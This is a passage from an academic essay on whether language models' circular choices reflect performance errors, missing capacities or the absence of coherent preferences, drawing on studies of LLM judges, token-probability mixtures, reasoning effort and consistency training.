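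Most of these inconsistencies are not cycles. If a model values A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $15 more than C, the amounts do not add up, but the order is still transitive. So a model can fail this test and still have a cycle rate of zero. The questions were also about another person's preferences, so inconsistent answers are inconsistent estimates of those preferences and may have nothing to do with the model's own.

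Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, looked at medical decisions instead. They described patients to a model and asked how likely each was to have a particular condition. Separately, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers, they estimated how heavily the model seemed to penalize missing an illness, raising a false alarm and deferring.

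Suppose the estimated costs are 10 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral, and the model estimates a 20% chance of illness. The expected cost is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ruling the illness out, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing it and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model would defer. Yamin and colleagues counted how often each model made the decision with the lowest expected cost.

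| Model | Description of the patient only | Model's own probability added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The second column shows that every model became more consistent when it could see a number it had already produced. But seeing the number also changed the estimated costs. The models acted as if deferring had become more costly, so they were following a different rule, not just applying the old one more carefully. The gain in consistency therefore isn't clear evidence of performance errors.

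A model could also score 100% by deferring in every case, because the researchers would infer that deferring had no downside for it. Models did defer almost every time in some of the tests without the added probability. These scores therefore measure how well a simple rule describes a model's decisions, and they can't be converted directly into a cycle rate.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, and the 15.3% cycle rate in *LFQA-HP-1M* comes from such a task. When a judge picks the better of two answers, it applies a standard that someone has given it, much as a teacher might give top marks to an essay she did not enjoy. Unlike a preference for leisure questions, its verdicts can be wrong by that standard. A cycle of verdicts is therefore evidence of bad judgement, but only weak evidence about what the model itself prefers.

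In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an answer's style sways such judges. They asked four models to choose between pairs of answers, then made the losing answer more confident, wordier or more flattering and asked again. The judges changed their verdicts in about 35% of cases. When they instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewrites reversed the result only about 9% of the time.

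In another test, the two answers in each pair followed the instructions equally well. Judges that scored answers separately gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of these pairs. Judges that compared the answers directly could declare a tie, but did so only 2% to 7% of the time.

This reluctance to declare ties could easily produce cycles. If three answers are equally good and a judge still picks a winner in each pair, it must choose on some basis other than quality. It might prefer the first answer to the second for its confidence, the second to the third for its length, and the third to the first for its flattery, just as different coloured balls settled the choices between the three boxes of ornaments. If the judge chose at random instead, a quarter of such triples would be circular on average.

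Scoring each answer separately prevents cycles, because fixed scores always produce a ranking, even if it is badly wrong. The absence of cycles is therefore not evidence that the judge could compare answers consistently.

### Three models with the same rate

A low cycle rate is evidence of general success if the options are hard enough to compare and the model's answers depend on what the options are. On Smith's account of capacities, though, the successes also need a common structure behind them.

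*Utility Engineering* offers some evidence of such a structure. The researchers showed a model one outcome at a time and tried to predict, from its internal activity, the value its choices implied for that outcome. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the predicted values were little better than chance at identifying which of two outcomes the model would choose. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, they were almost as good as values fitted directly to the model's choices. This suggests that the larger model has something like a value for each outcome before it compares any two, but it does not prove that the model uses these values when it chooses.

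Even when a low rate reflects a real ability, it does not explain the cycles that remain. Suppose three models each have a cycle rate of 2.5%, based on one answer per pair:

- The first ranks all its options but picks the lower-ranked one about 2.6% of the time, at random.
- The second makes no random errors, but one triple in 40 contains a cycle that appears every time anyone asks.
- The third ranks most options perfectly, but one triple in ten consists of abstract sculptures, and it chooses between those at random.

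The first model makes performance errors. The second may be following a rule that sometimes produces circular choices, as Fred does when he chooses lunch, and on Baumann's view it may have made no error. The third may lack the capacity to compare sculptures or have no preferences about them.

Repeating the questions would help tell the models apart. The first model's cycles would mostly disappear once the researchers took majority answers. The second's would stay the same, and the third's would change from one round to the next but always involve sculptures. But repetition would not show whether the second model could rank its options if it saw all three together, or whether the third could learn to compare sculptures.

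## Why do language models' choices run in circles?

Goldstein argues that language models choose in circles because they answer by predicting the next word. He claims that any system that answers this way will make some circular choices, and that these are not lapses from an underlying order of preference. His argument proves less than he claims, but it starts from a model whose answers reflect several rankings at once, and Chawla and colleagues found signs of something similar in the choices of several real models.

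### Four rankings that add up to a circle

Suppose someone asks a model to choose between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A, each time in a new conversation. The model learned from text by people with many different preferences, so it gives some probability to each answer. Goldstein imagines that these probabilities come from four rankings with different weights.

| Ranking, best first | Weight | A over B | B over C | C over A |
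|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| BCA | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CAB | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| CBA | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A model that always gives its most likely answer picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time it is asked. If it would also pay a little for each swap, a dealer can keep taking its money by repeating the same swaps. Yet every ranking in the table is transitive, as were the three rankings of Jim's adviser.

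Chatbots usually sample their answers instead. If the model draws each answer independently, it produces this cycle with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and the reverse cycle with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. Its choices therefore form a cycle 28% of the time, slightly more often than coin tosses would. If it drew one ranking at the start and kept it for all three questions, its choices would never form a cycle, so the cycles depend on the model answering each question separately.

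A person who was unsure what to value could avoid the problem by averaging. Suppose she gives each option 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for last, and weights the points as in the table. A scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and B and C also score 1, so she has no preference among them. With other weights she might have a favourite, but average scores cannot produce a cycle. Goldstein thinks next-word predictors cannot work like this, because picking the most valuable action and picking the most likely continuation of a text are different tasks. He doubts that more data or computing power would turn one into the other.

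He makes a similar argument about probabilities. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model has three competing estimates of how likely they are.

| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answers are 30% for A and 40% for B. But two of the three estimates put "A or B" at 30%, and together they outweigh the third, so the model answers 30% for "A or B". If the model trades $100 bets at these prices, it will pay $70 for separate bets on A and B, sell a bet on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

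### Why he thinks these are not performance errors

According to Goldstein, psychologists explain human irrationality by an underlying competence and something that interferes with it. The interference may be noise, as in Goldstein's imagined organism that has a 95% chance of maximising its utility in any decision and a 5% chance of choosing at random. It may also be a specific bias that distorts certain choices. In both cases, the best explanation of the behaviour includes what the agent was trying to do.

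He thinks language models' circular choices are better explained by the models following their token probabilities. When the model in his example picks C over A, nothing has interfered with that process.

He thinks this is a serious problem for the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a system when those attitudes best explain its behaviour, and here the token probabilities seem to explain it better. He accepts that people can have beliefs and desires despite some incoherence, and suggests that it might be enough for a model to behave as coherently as people do. But he expects incoherence to be common in models, because they routinely spread their probability over many continuations. If he is right, their cycles are not failures of rationality, so they are neither performance errors nor capacity failures.

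*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) argues that if language models think, they probably do so only by association, in an arational way. It might therefore be wrong to call a model irrational even if it thinks.

Goldstein's paper still seems to be a manuscript. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites it as one, and nobody seems to have published a reply devoted to it.

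### How much disagreement does a cycle need?

Goldstein says the architecture of language models guarantees that their preferences are intransitive, but his example shows only that they can be. If one ranking has more than half the weight, its answer is the most likely one for every pair of options. A model that picks the most likely answer then follows that ranking, so its preferences are transitive. He recognises this limit in a footnote on probabilities, where he requires the most likely hypothesis to have less than half the weight.

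Even when no ranking has a majority, the model's most likely answers need not form a cycle. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for ABC, 0.3 for ACB and 0.3 for BAC. The model then picks A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C every time, so its most likely answers form the ranking ABC.

Only some mixes of rankings produce a circle. For the most likely answers to run from A to B to C and back to A, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A must each exceed ½, so their sum must exceed 1.5. That sum is 1 plus the combined weight of ABC, BCA and CAB, the rankings that agree with two of the circle's three steps. Those three rankings must therefore have more than half the total weight, and in the example they have 0.8. If the weights for all six possible rankings were picked at random, with every combination equally likely, the most likely answers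 would form a circle, in one direction or the other, only one time in 16.

A model that samples from two rankings is not always open to a money pump, although Goldstein says it is. For example, a model that samples only from ABC and ACB always picks A over B and C. Only its choice between B and C varies, and either choice leaves it with a ranking. Two rankings of three options can produce a cycle only if the first option in one is the last in the other. ABC and BCA meet this condition, and with equal weights they produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

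A model that can rank thousands of things probably has rankings that disagree in this way about some of them, so he is probably right that cycles exist somewhere. But a few local cycles would not show that a model has no desires. He admits that it is hard to say how widespread incoherent choices are, and that much depends on whether the model's rankings largely agree. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o rarely chose in a circle, so its rankings seem to agree on most of the outcomes tested there.

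### What the token probabilities must be like

The argument assumes that an ideally rational model would be "semantically coherent", meaning that its token probabilities depend on what sentences mean. For example, it would be as likely to answer "yes" to "Is A true?" as "no" to "Is A not true?". When such a model chooses between options, its answers for every pair come from a single set of weighted rankings. This is the same mixture of rankings that psychologists have tested in people, so any model that fails the sum test is not semantically coherent.

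Goldstein considers whether a model could avoid cycles by giving up semantic coherence. It might choose between A and B and between B and C in the usual way, then put nearly all its probability on whichever answer about A and C completes a ranking. He leaves open whether this could work for a whole language, but expects training to discourage it, since a model that ignored how often people choose C over A would predict text less accurately. He also thinks semantic coherence is a reasonable ideal. Without it, a model can learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space and still be unable to name the first woman to do so. GPT-4 had this problem less often than GPT-3.

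Real models often seem to fall short of the ideal. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of future events, using a separate chat for each question. They checked the answers against three rules, one of which requires different descriptions of the same event to get the same probability. For nearly every combination of model and rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half the cases. Some of these violations may come from sampling, which can produce different answers even to identical questions. But if the token probabilities themselves change with the wording, they could cause cycles as easily as prevent them.

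Goldstein also assumes that a model will be uncertain which option to choose. He says that training discourages extreme predictions and that people's statements about preference vary as much as their statements about anything else. But a model can be uncertain without being incoherent. If it picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.6 each, its most likely answers still rank A above B and B above C.

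His reasons for expecting so much uncertainty also apply mainly to models that have only learned to predict text. Further training on human ratings seems relevant here, though he considers it irrelevant to his argument. If raters consistently reward one answer, this training can push the model towards that answer even where the text it first learned from was divided.

Finally, he asks whether a model might have coherent preferences that its outputs don't reveal. He imagines a person trapped inside a language model, able to set its token probabilities but not to choose its words directly. Her friends couldn't work out her desires from the model's bets, but she would still have them. He accepts that this is possible, and that a neural network could contain values for different outcomes and use them to set its token probabilities. But he argues that the outputs would still be incoherent, so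 the internal states could not play the role that beliefs and desires play in rational action.

This last step is doubtful. The trapped person could put a probability of 0.9 on her preferred answer in every pair, and a system that always took the most likely answer would then express her ranking perfectly. Sampling would add some errors, but they would be errors in expressing a ranking she still had. The evidence that a large Llama model's internal activity predicts its choices is at least compatible with the model's choices being produced this way.

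### Does following token probabilities rule out competence?

Goldstein's organism follows its ranking 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, so in any pair it picks the higher-ranked option 97.5% of the time. Suppose a language model puts 95% of its weight on the same ranking and spreads the rest evenly over every possible ranking. If it samples each answer, it also picks the higher-ranked option 97.5% of the time, so the two behave identically. If the organism has a competence that noise sometimes disturbs, an interpretationist has to say the same of the model.

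The model can have competence even though engineers can describe exactly how it produces its errors. A neuroscientist might one day describe the organism's errors just as exactly, and the organism would still have its competence. So an explanation in terms of competence and a complete explanation in terms of token probabilities can both be true, provided the probabilities are orderly enough.

This is part of a wider dispute over whether models succeed through humanlike capacities or shallow pattern matching, which Millière and Buckner (2026) survey in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Cappelen and Dever (2025), who argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, criticise the "Just an X" sceptic, who dismisses such claims because the system is just a predictor of text or something similar. Goldstein is a different kind of sceptic. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, he and Levinstein answer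 the objection that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot represent the world. His case against desires depends on how incoherent the outputs are, but interpretationists need not demand much coherence. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have attitudes.

Models also differ greatly in how incoherent they are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. They calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, which guarantees the bettor a profit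 of about 1.1 cents per dollar.

The average profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' forecasts varied much less in accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the researchers told it how often the stock's recent returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when they told it how to make the forecast.

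All 15 models choose their words from token probabilities, so that alone cannot explain a hundredfold difference between them. An explanation must cover how the probabilities of related answers fit together, and one plausible explanation is that some models keep better track than others of how events are related. These results concern probabilities, not preferences, but Goldstein makes the same argument about both.

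He may still be right about some models on some questions. If a model's weights are as evenly spread as those in his example, no ranking stands out as the one that noise disturbs, so calling its cycles performance errors would be misleading. They might instead reflect a capacity failure, if the model could not settle on a ranking even when it had reason to. He accepts that a model could in principle become coherent if it saw its earlier answers, which it cannot do in separate conversations. But someone with firm tastes in cheese can answer consistently without remembering what she said before.

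### Looking for rankings in real choices

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices of seven freely downloadable models. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which made 1,225 pairs. Each question had four wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

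The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which any single ranking with simple random noise satisfies. The researchers measured how far the models' choices fell short of this condition and averaged the shortfalls. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from a single noisy ranking to see how large a shortfall would arise by chance.

The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task, and this held when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. Andrews doubts that a model's answers need to be consistent across different roles, but a difference in roles cannot explain inconsistency within one wording.

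The size of the effect varied widely. With the wording and order fixed, OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall on the moral dilemmas was typically about 9 percentage points larger than chance would produce. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the difference was only 0.02 points. A model can also have a shortfall without having a cycle. If it picks x over y and y over z 80% of the time, but x over z only 70% of the time, it violates the strong condition, but its majority choices still rank x first, y second and z third.

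Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain such choices, but the test rules out only noise that affects each item independently. A model with one ranking could also fail the test if it made more errors on some pairs than on others. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle about the athlete, the executive and the old woman is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because uneven errors could produce it only if the model usually chose against its own ranking on at least one pair.

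The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices. In the mixture, the model draws a ranking for each question according to fixed weights. Ranking *k* gives every item a score θ, and the model picks item *i* over item *j* with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))),

where αₖ is the chance that it ignores the scores and tosses a coin. To summarise the weights πₖ, the researchers calculated an effective number of rankings,

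exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ),

which is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 2 when two rankings share it equally.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
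| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a fit that the statistical procedure did not reach reliably. The highest figures are also uncertain, because in tests on simulated data the procedure recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and it could not find more than five.

The human figure of 2.57 comes from three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first ranks the lives of children and pregnant women high and tends to rank those of executives and criminals low. The second ranks doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. But these answers came from many people, so the figure may mostly reflect disagreement between them. It does not show that GPT-OSS 20B is more divided than an individual person.

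To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their results from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence that the models' inconsistencies follow patterns that a single ranking can't capture.

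It is weaker evidence that the models contain several sets of preferences. Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a "parliament of thoughts", but their mixture draws a new ranking for each question. Other processes could produce the same results. In Goldstein's example, the model makes each choice in the circle with probability 0.6. A model with no rankings would do the same if it followed a fixed circular rule one time in five and otherwise chose between the two options at random, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Birnbaum could separate such cases in people by looking at which answers occurred together, but answers from unconnected conversations cannot be grouped in this way. The researchers acknowledge that their rankings need independent support, perhaps from the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

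### Inconsistent with only one ranking

The mixture does not explain the inconsistencies in some cases, where the test rejected a single ranking but the mixture contained only one. Gemma 4 31B has an effective number of 1.00 on the moral dilemmas, but its average shortfall was typically about 3.3 points larger than chance would produce. OLMo 3 7B has the same effective number on half-lives, with an excess of 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study.

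The models may compare options feature by feature, as Fred compares lunches. Chawla and colleagues mention this possibility but pursue only the explanation based on several rankings. They also note that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across items.

The labels may be another cause. The researchers labelled the options with random letters to keep the models from favouring "A" or "B", but according to their published procedure, they drew the letters once for each pair and reused them in every version of the question. If a model tends to choose K over Q, that tendency would favour the same item every time a pair appeared in a given wording and order. Different letters would influence the next pair. The results could then violate strong stochastic transitivity even if the model had a single ranking. The effect would probably be strongest where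 the model has the least knowledge, which might explain OLMo's results on half-lives.

Chawla and colleagues did not test separately for an effect of the letters. Such an effect cannot easily explain why mixtures predicted the omitted pairs better, since those pairs had their own randomly chosen letters. But if the letters cause some of the violations, they act like position bias and may hide a preference order the model would otherwise show.

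### Cycles about facts

If a model applies different values on different occasions, its circular choices about whom to sacrifice may contain no mistake, just as Jim's adviser makes no mistake by changing her ranking from day to day. But each city has only one population, so if three answers comparing city populations form a circle, at least one of them is wrong.

DeepSeek-R1 14B is inconsistent about Denver, the 19th largest US city. In two of its fitted rankings, with weights of 29% and 12%, Denver is third and nearly tied with New York. In the ranking with the most weight, it is 41st out of 50. About 14% of the triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 6%. Qwen 2.5 14B is similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" because the errors are concentrated on particular items.

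The factual tasks also weaken the case for reading the moral rankings as systems of values. The same method finds an effective number of 4.86 rankings in OLMo's answers about city populations, which different values can't explain. Some of the moral rankings are also hard to interpret. For example, one of Gemma 3 12B's rankings favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

DeepSeek's trouble with Denver looks like a local gap in knowledge, which the model fills differently on different occasions. Ordinary slips would not concentrate on one city. The model also seems able to put cities in order generally, since its scores for them correlate strongly with their actual populations.

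## Do the cycles go away when a model reasons longer, sees its earlier choices or is retrained?

More capable models usually produce fewer preference cycles, but comparing models is a poor way to find out why any one of them produces cycles, because models can differ in size, training and position bias at once. GPT-4o's low cycle rate, for example, is no evidence that a weaker model could have done better. Researchers can learn more by changing the conditions for a single model and counting its cycles again. If the cycles disappear when the model has more time to reason or sees its earlier answers, it probably had the capacity to avoid them, but if they disappear only after retraining, the training may have created that capacity.

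### Same model, different conditions

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They adapt the idea from philosophers' accounts of human abilities, without assuming that models are agents. To apply their proposal, a researcher has to choose questions and decide which answers count as success. In one of their examples, testing Kevin on Yuan vases helps show whether he can tell Ming vases from forgeries only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough. Similarly, a model's transitive choices between investments may be poor evidence that its choices between jokes are transitive.

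Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Together these determine how the model turns a list of tokens into logits. They treat the sampling method, any hidden instructions from the developer and the rest of the software as background conditions.

A new prompt or more room to reason doesn't change a model's parameters, so if the model then chooses transitively, that is evidence about the same model. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) does change the parameters and so, strictly speaking, produces a different model. If the fine-tuned model chooses transitively, that doesn't show the original could have.

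Transitive answers given with help are good evidence of a capacity for transitive preferences only when the help doesn't supply the ranking. If a researcher lists the options from best to worst and tells the model to follow the list, transitive answers show only that it can follow a list.

### More time to reason

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

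| Axiom | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose the same option when the two options swapped places |
| Transitivity | Choose within all three pairs of a triple without violating transitivity |
| Continuity | Switch only once between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% |
| Independence | Keep its preference between two lotteries when the researchers mixed the same third lottery into both |

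Some of these models, such as Qwen3, can answer either immediately or after written reasoning, so the two modes can be compared with the same parameters. The OLMo comparison is less controlled because its reasoning and instruction-following versions are separately trained models. Tak and colleagues always took the most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain the difference.

Models that reasoned before choosing complied with the axioms more consistently. Tak and colleagues scored transitivity separately but discuss the four axioms together, so some of the overall gain may come from completeness, which is largely a test of position bias. In a separate experiment with urns, the instruction-following version of OLMo 3 7B mostly chose by the order of the options. If reasoning removes this bias, it should also remove any cycles the bias causes.

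The transitivity test was also fairly easy to pass. Models could answer "Indifferent", and a model that always did so would get a perfect score. In one triple, the options were to tell a lie that saves a life, tell the truth and cause a death, or stay silent and cause a death. If a model prefers the lie to both alternatives, its preferences cannot form a cycle, however it ranks those two.

The results on gambles suggest how reasoning might help. Without reasoning, models' choices often barely depended on whether the gamble or the sure amount was worth more on average. When models reasoned, their choices switched sharply at the point where the two were equal, although nobody had told them to maximise their average winnings. A model that reliably picks the option with the higher average value cannot produce a cycle, because each option has a single value. There is no such formula for jokes,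 so reasoning may help less there.

It is also unclear how much the written reasoning determines the answer. When Qwen3 8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it wrote in its reasoning that an AI cannot receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then it chose the $30.

Other studies also find that reasoning usually helps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models chose almost completely rationally when they reasoned step by step. Without it, they chose noisily and sometimes ignored probabilities. *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026) finds that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns, although it measures something other than cycles. But in the medical decisions that Yamin and colleagues studied, GPT-5 was less consistent at high reasoning effort than at minimal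 effort until it saw its own probability estimate.

If cycles disappear when the model reasons longer, it had some relevant capacity. Its own parameters produced the reasoning, unlike Ignorant John, who had to read other people's papers to find the answer. The evidence is stronger when each question comes in a new conversation, because the model then has to arrive at the same ranking three times without seeing its earlier answers. But this shows only that the model can choose transitively when it can write out its reasoning first. It may be unable to do so in a single token, just as a reader may need pencil and paper to work out a nested clause.

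A model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning may itself come from training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning models with conversational ones on risky choices. The reasoning models chose more rationally and, unlike the conversational models, were insensitive to the order and framing of the options. Paired comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. Turning reasoning on can therefore show that a model has a capacity now, but it can't show how the model acquired it.

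Tak and colleagues also ran, in effect, the reverse experiment. They pushed models towards fear, anger, sadness or joy, either by telling them to act out the emotion or by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. Compliance with the axioms fell modestly, and fell further when the push was stronger. Neither method changes the parameters, so any capacity the model had before should still be there. That makes the extra violations good candidates for performance errors. Their cause is also more certain than the cause of Ruth's circular choices after a double shift, because the researchers introduced the interference themselves.

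### When the test gets in the way

Language researchers have a similar problem. A model might give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, yet answer wrongly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Besides knowing the grammar, it has to understand the word "grammatical" and reply in the right format, and these extra demands can hide what it is able to do. Harding and Sharadin note that evaluators increasingly look at token probabilities instead of written answers, which removes some of these demands.

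A forced choice also tests abilities unrelated to preference. The model has to match each label to its option, avoid any bias toward answering "A" and reply in a form the researchers' software can read. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a capability failure, since the cause may be unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer. A cycle involves three answers, so these problems have three chances to occur.

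*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to locate a failure when a task depends on earlier steps. It measures how often a model succeeds normally, when researchers supply correct results for the earlier steps, and when they supply false ones.

This method could help explain DeepSeek-R1 14B's inconsistent answers about the population of Denver. Researchers could give the model the correct figure before each comparison. If its answers then formed a ranking, it could probably order cities all along and was missing one fact. They could also give it a false figure of five million. A model that can order cities should then place Denver second, behind New York, every time, which would be wrong but transitive.

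Preferences are harder to test this way, because there is usually no separate fact to supply. A researcher who tells the model how much it values each option has given it the ranking. Showing the model its own earlier choices is a more natural way to help, but those choices can also contain the answer.

### Seeing its earlier choices

Goldstein's argument is about questions asked in separate conversations. If the questions come in the same conversation, each new prompt contains the model's earlier answers, and he accepts that a very powerful model could keep its later answers consistent with them. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be coherent across conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists only within a single conversation.

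Goldstein compares such a context agent to a resolute chooser. Suppose such a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Once she has explicitly chosen A over B and B over C, she sticks with A over C, although she would otherwise have chosen C. He leaves open whether a model that behaves like this gets coherent preferences from its first answers or still has circular preferences that those answers override.

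A useful experiment would be to ask the questions in a different order in several new conversations, because a model could have the same circular leanings as the resolute chooser but always respect what its earlier answers imply.

| First two questions | Its answers | Last answer | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? B or C? | A, then B | A over C | ABC |
| B or C? C or A? | B, then C | B over A | BCA |
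| C or A? A or B? | C, then A | C over B | CAB |

No conversation contains a cycle, but the ranking each one produces depends entirely on which questions came first. A model with one underlying ranking would reach that ranking repeatedly across conversations. If it picked the higher-ranked option 90% of the time whenever its earlier answers left the choice open, 73% to 81% of its conversations would end in that ranking, depending on the order of the questions.

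A result like the one in the table would show that the model had no ranking before the conversation, but it might have formed one during it. To find out, researchers could check whether the ranking ABC affects what the model does later in the same conversation, for example when it recommends one of the three options to a user.

Researchers could also plant false answers. Suppose a model normally ranks A above B and B above C, but its prompt says that it has just chosen B over A and C over B. If it now picks C over A, it is following the record rather than its usual ranking. If it picks A, the three choices in the transcript form a cycle, but only because the model never made two of them.

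Seeing earlier answers does not guarantee transitivity either. A model that has learned to predict what people write might read that Fred chose spaghetti over pizza and saltimbocca over spaghetti, each time because it tasted better. The model may then correctly predict that he will choose pizza over saltimbocca because the pizza is much cheaper. A model that becomes more consistent after seeing its own answers may also have switched to a different rule, as Yamin and colleagues' models seemed to.

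A person may stay corrected after a reminder, but a model's correction normally ends with the conversation because the reminder does not change the model's parameters. A cycle that returns in the next conversation is therefore not a sign of incapacity.

If each conversation has its own agent, no single agent has a cycle that is spread over three conversations. Similarly, three people who disagree about stamps do not have circular preferences, even if their separate choices form a circle. The cycle would then be neither a performance error nor a capacity failure. But if a customer lets the model trade from one account in many conversations, a dealer could still drain the account by trading around the cycle repeatedly.

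### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes using inconsistency as a training signal. A developer would generate choice problems, measure how far the model's answers are from fitting any single set of preferences, and penalise the model accordingly, without having to tell it which choices are right.

For preferences, he suggests shopping problems. Suppose a model has $10 a day to spend on coffee and tea.

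| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What it buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $8 |

On Monday, the model could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left for more coffee or tea. On Tuesday, it could have done the same with Monday's. If it always prefers more to less, its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. Longer cycles can appear with more days and baskets. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function can account for all the choices if they contain no such cycle.

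One way to measure the inconsistency is to calculate how much the budgets would have to shrink for the cycle to disappear. Each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so with only $8 to spend, the model would no longer be passing up a cheaper basket. The score is 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Consistent choices score 1 and incur no penalty. Andrews also considers measuring how much money a dealer could extract with a money pump, but that amount can jump when the choices change only slightly, which may make it less suitable for training.

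There may be little inconsistency to correct on problems as simple as this one. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's average consistency score was above 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision, better than people in comparable experiments. But those problems involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, and he thinks the penalty would have more inconsistency to correct on harder problems.

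Andrews reports no training run of his own, and most of the training experiments he reviews concern probabilities. In one, Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast events and rewarded it according to what happened. Its forecasts became more consistent with one another, although the training did not target consistency. Preferences usually can't be scored against outcomes in this way.

Two of the studies he cites come closer to preference. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) fine-tuned a model that forecasts number sequences on artificial shopping data without cycles, and it became much better at predicting consumers' choices. But predicting what consistent shoppers will buy is different from having consistent preferences. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) reduced language models' exposure to money pumps by correcting their outputs afterwards. This could protect a customer, but if the correction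 software puts the choices in order, the result is not evidence that the model can do so itself.

Andrews warns that "coherence is not enough", since coherent goals can still be terrible. A model can also be coherent by following a trivial rule. If it always chose the alphabetically first option, or spent its whole budget on coffee every day, it would never choose in a circle. Training that rewarded only consistency would reward these choices as much as consistent, sensible ones.

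A penalty could also encourage a model to patch its answers by picking whatever last answer completes a ranking. Goldstein expects ordinary training to discourage this, but training for coherence would encourage it.

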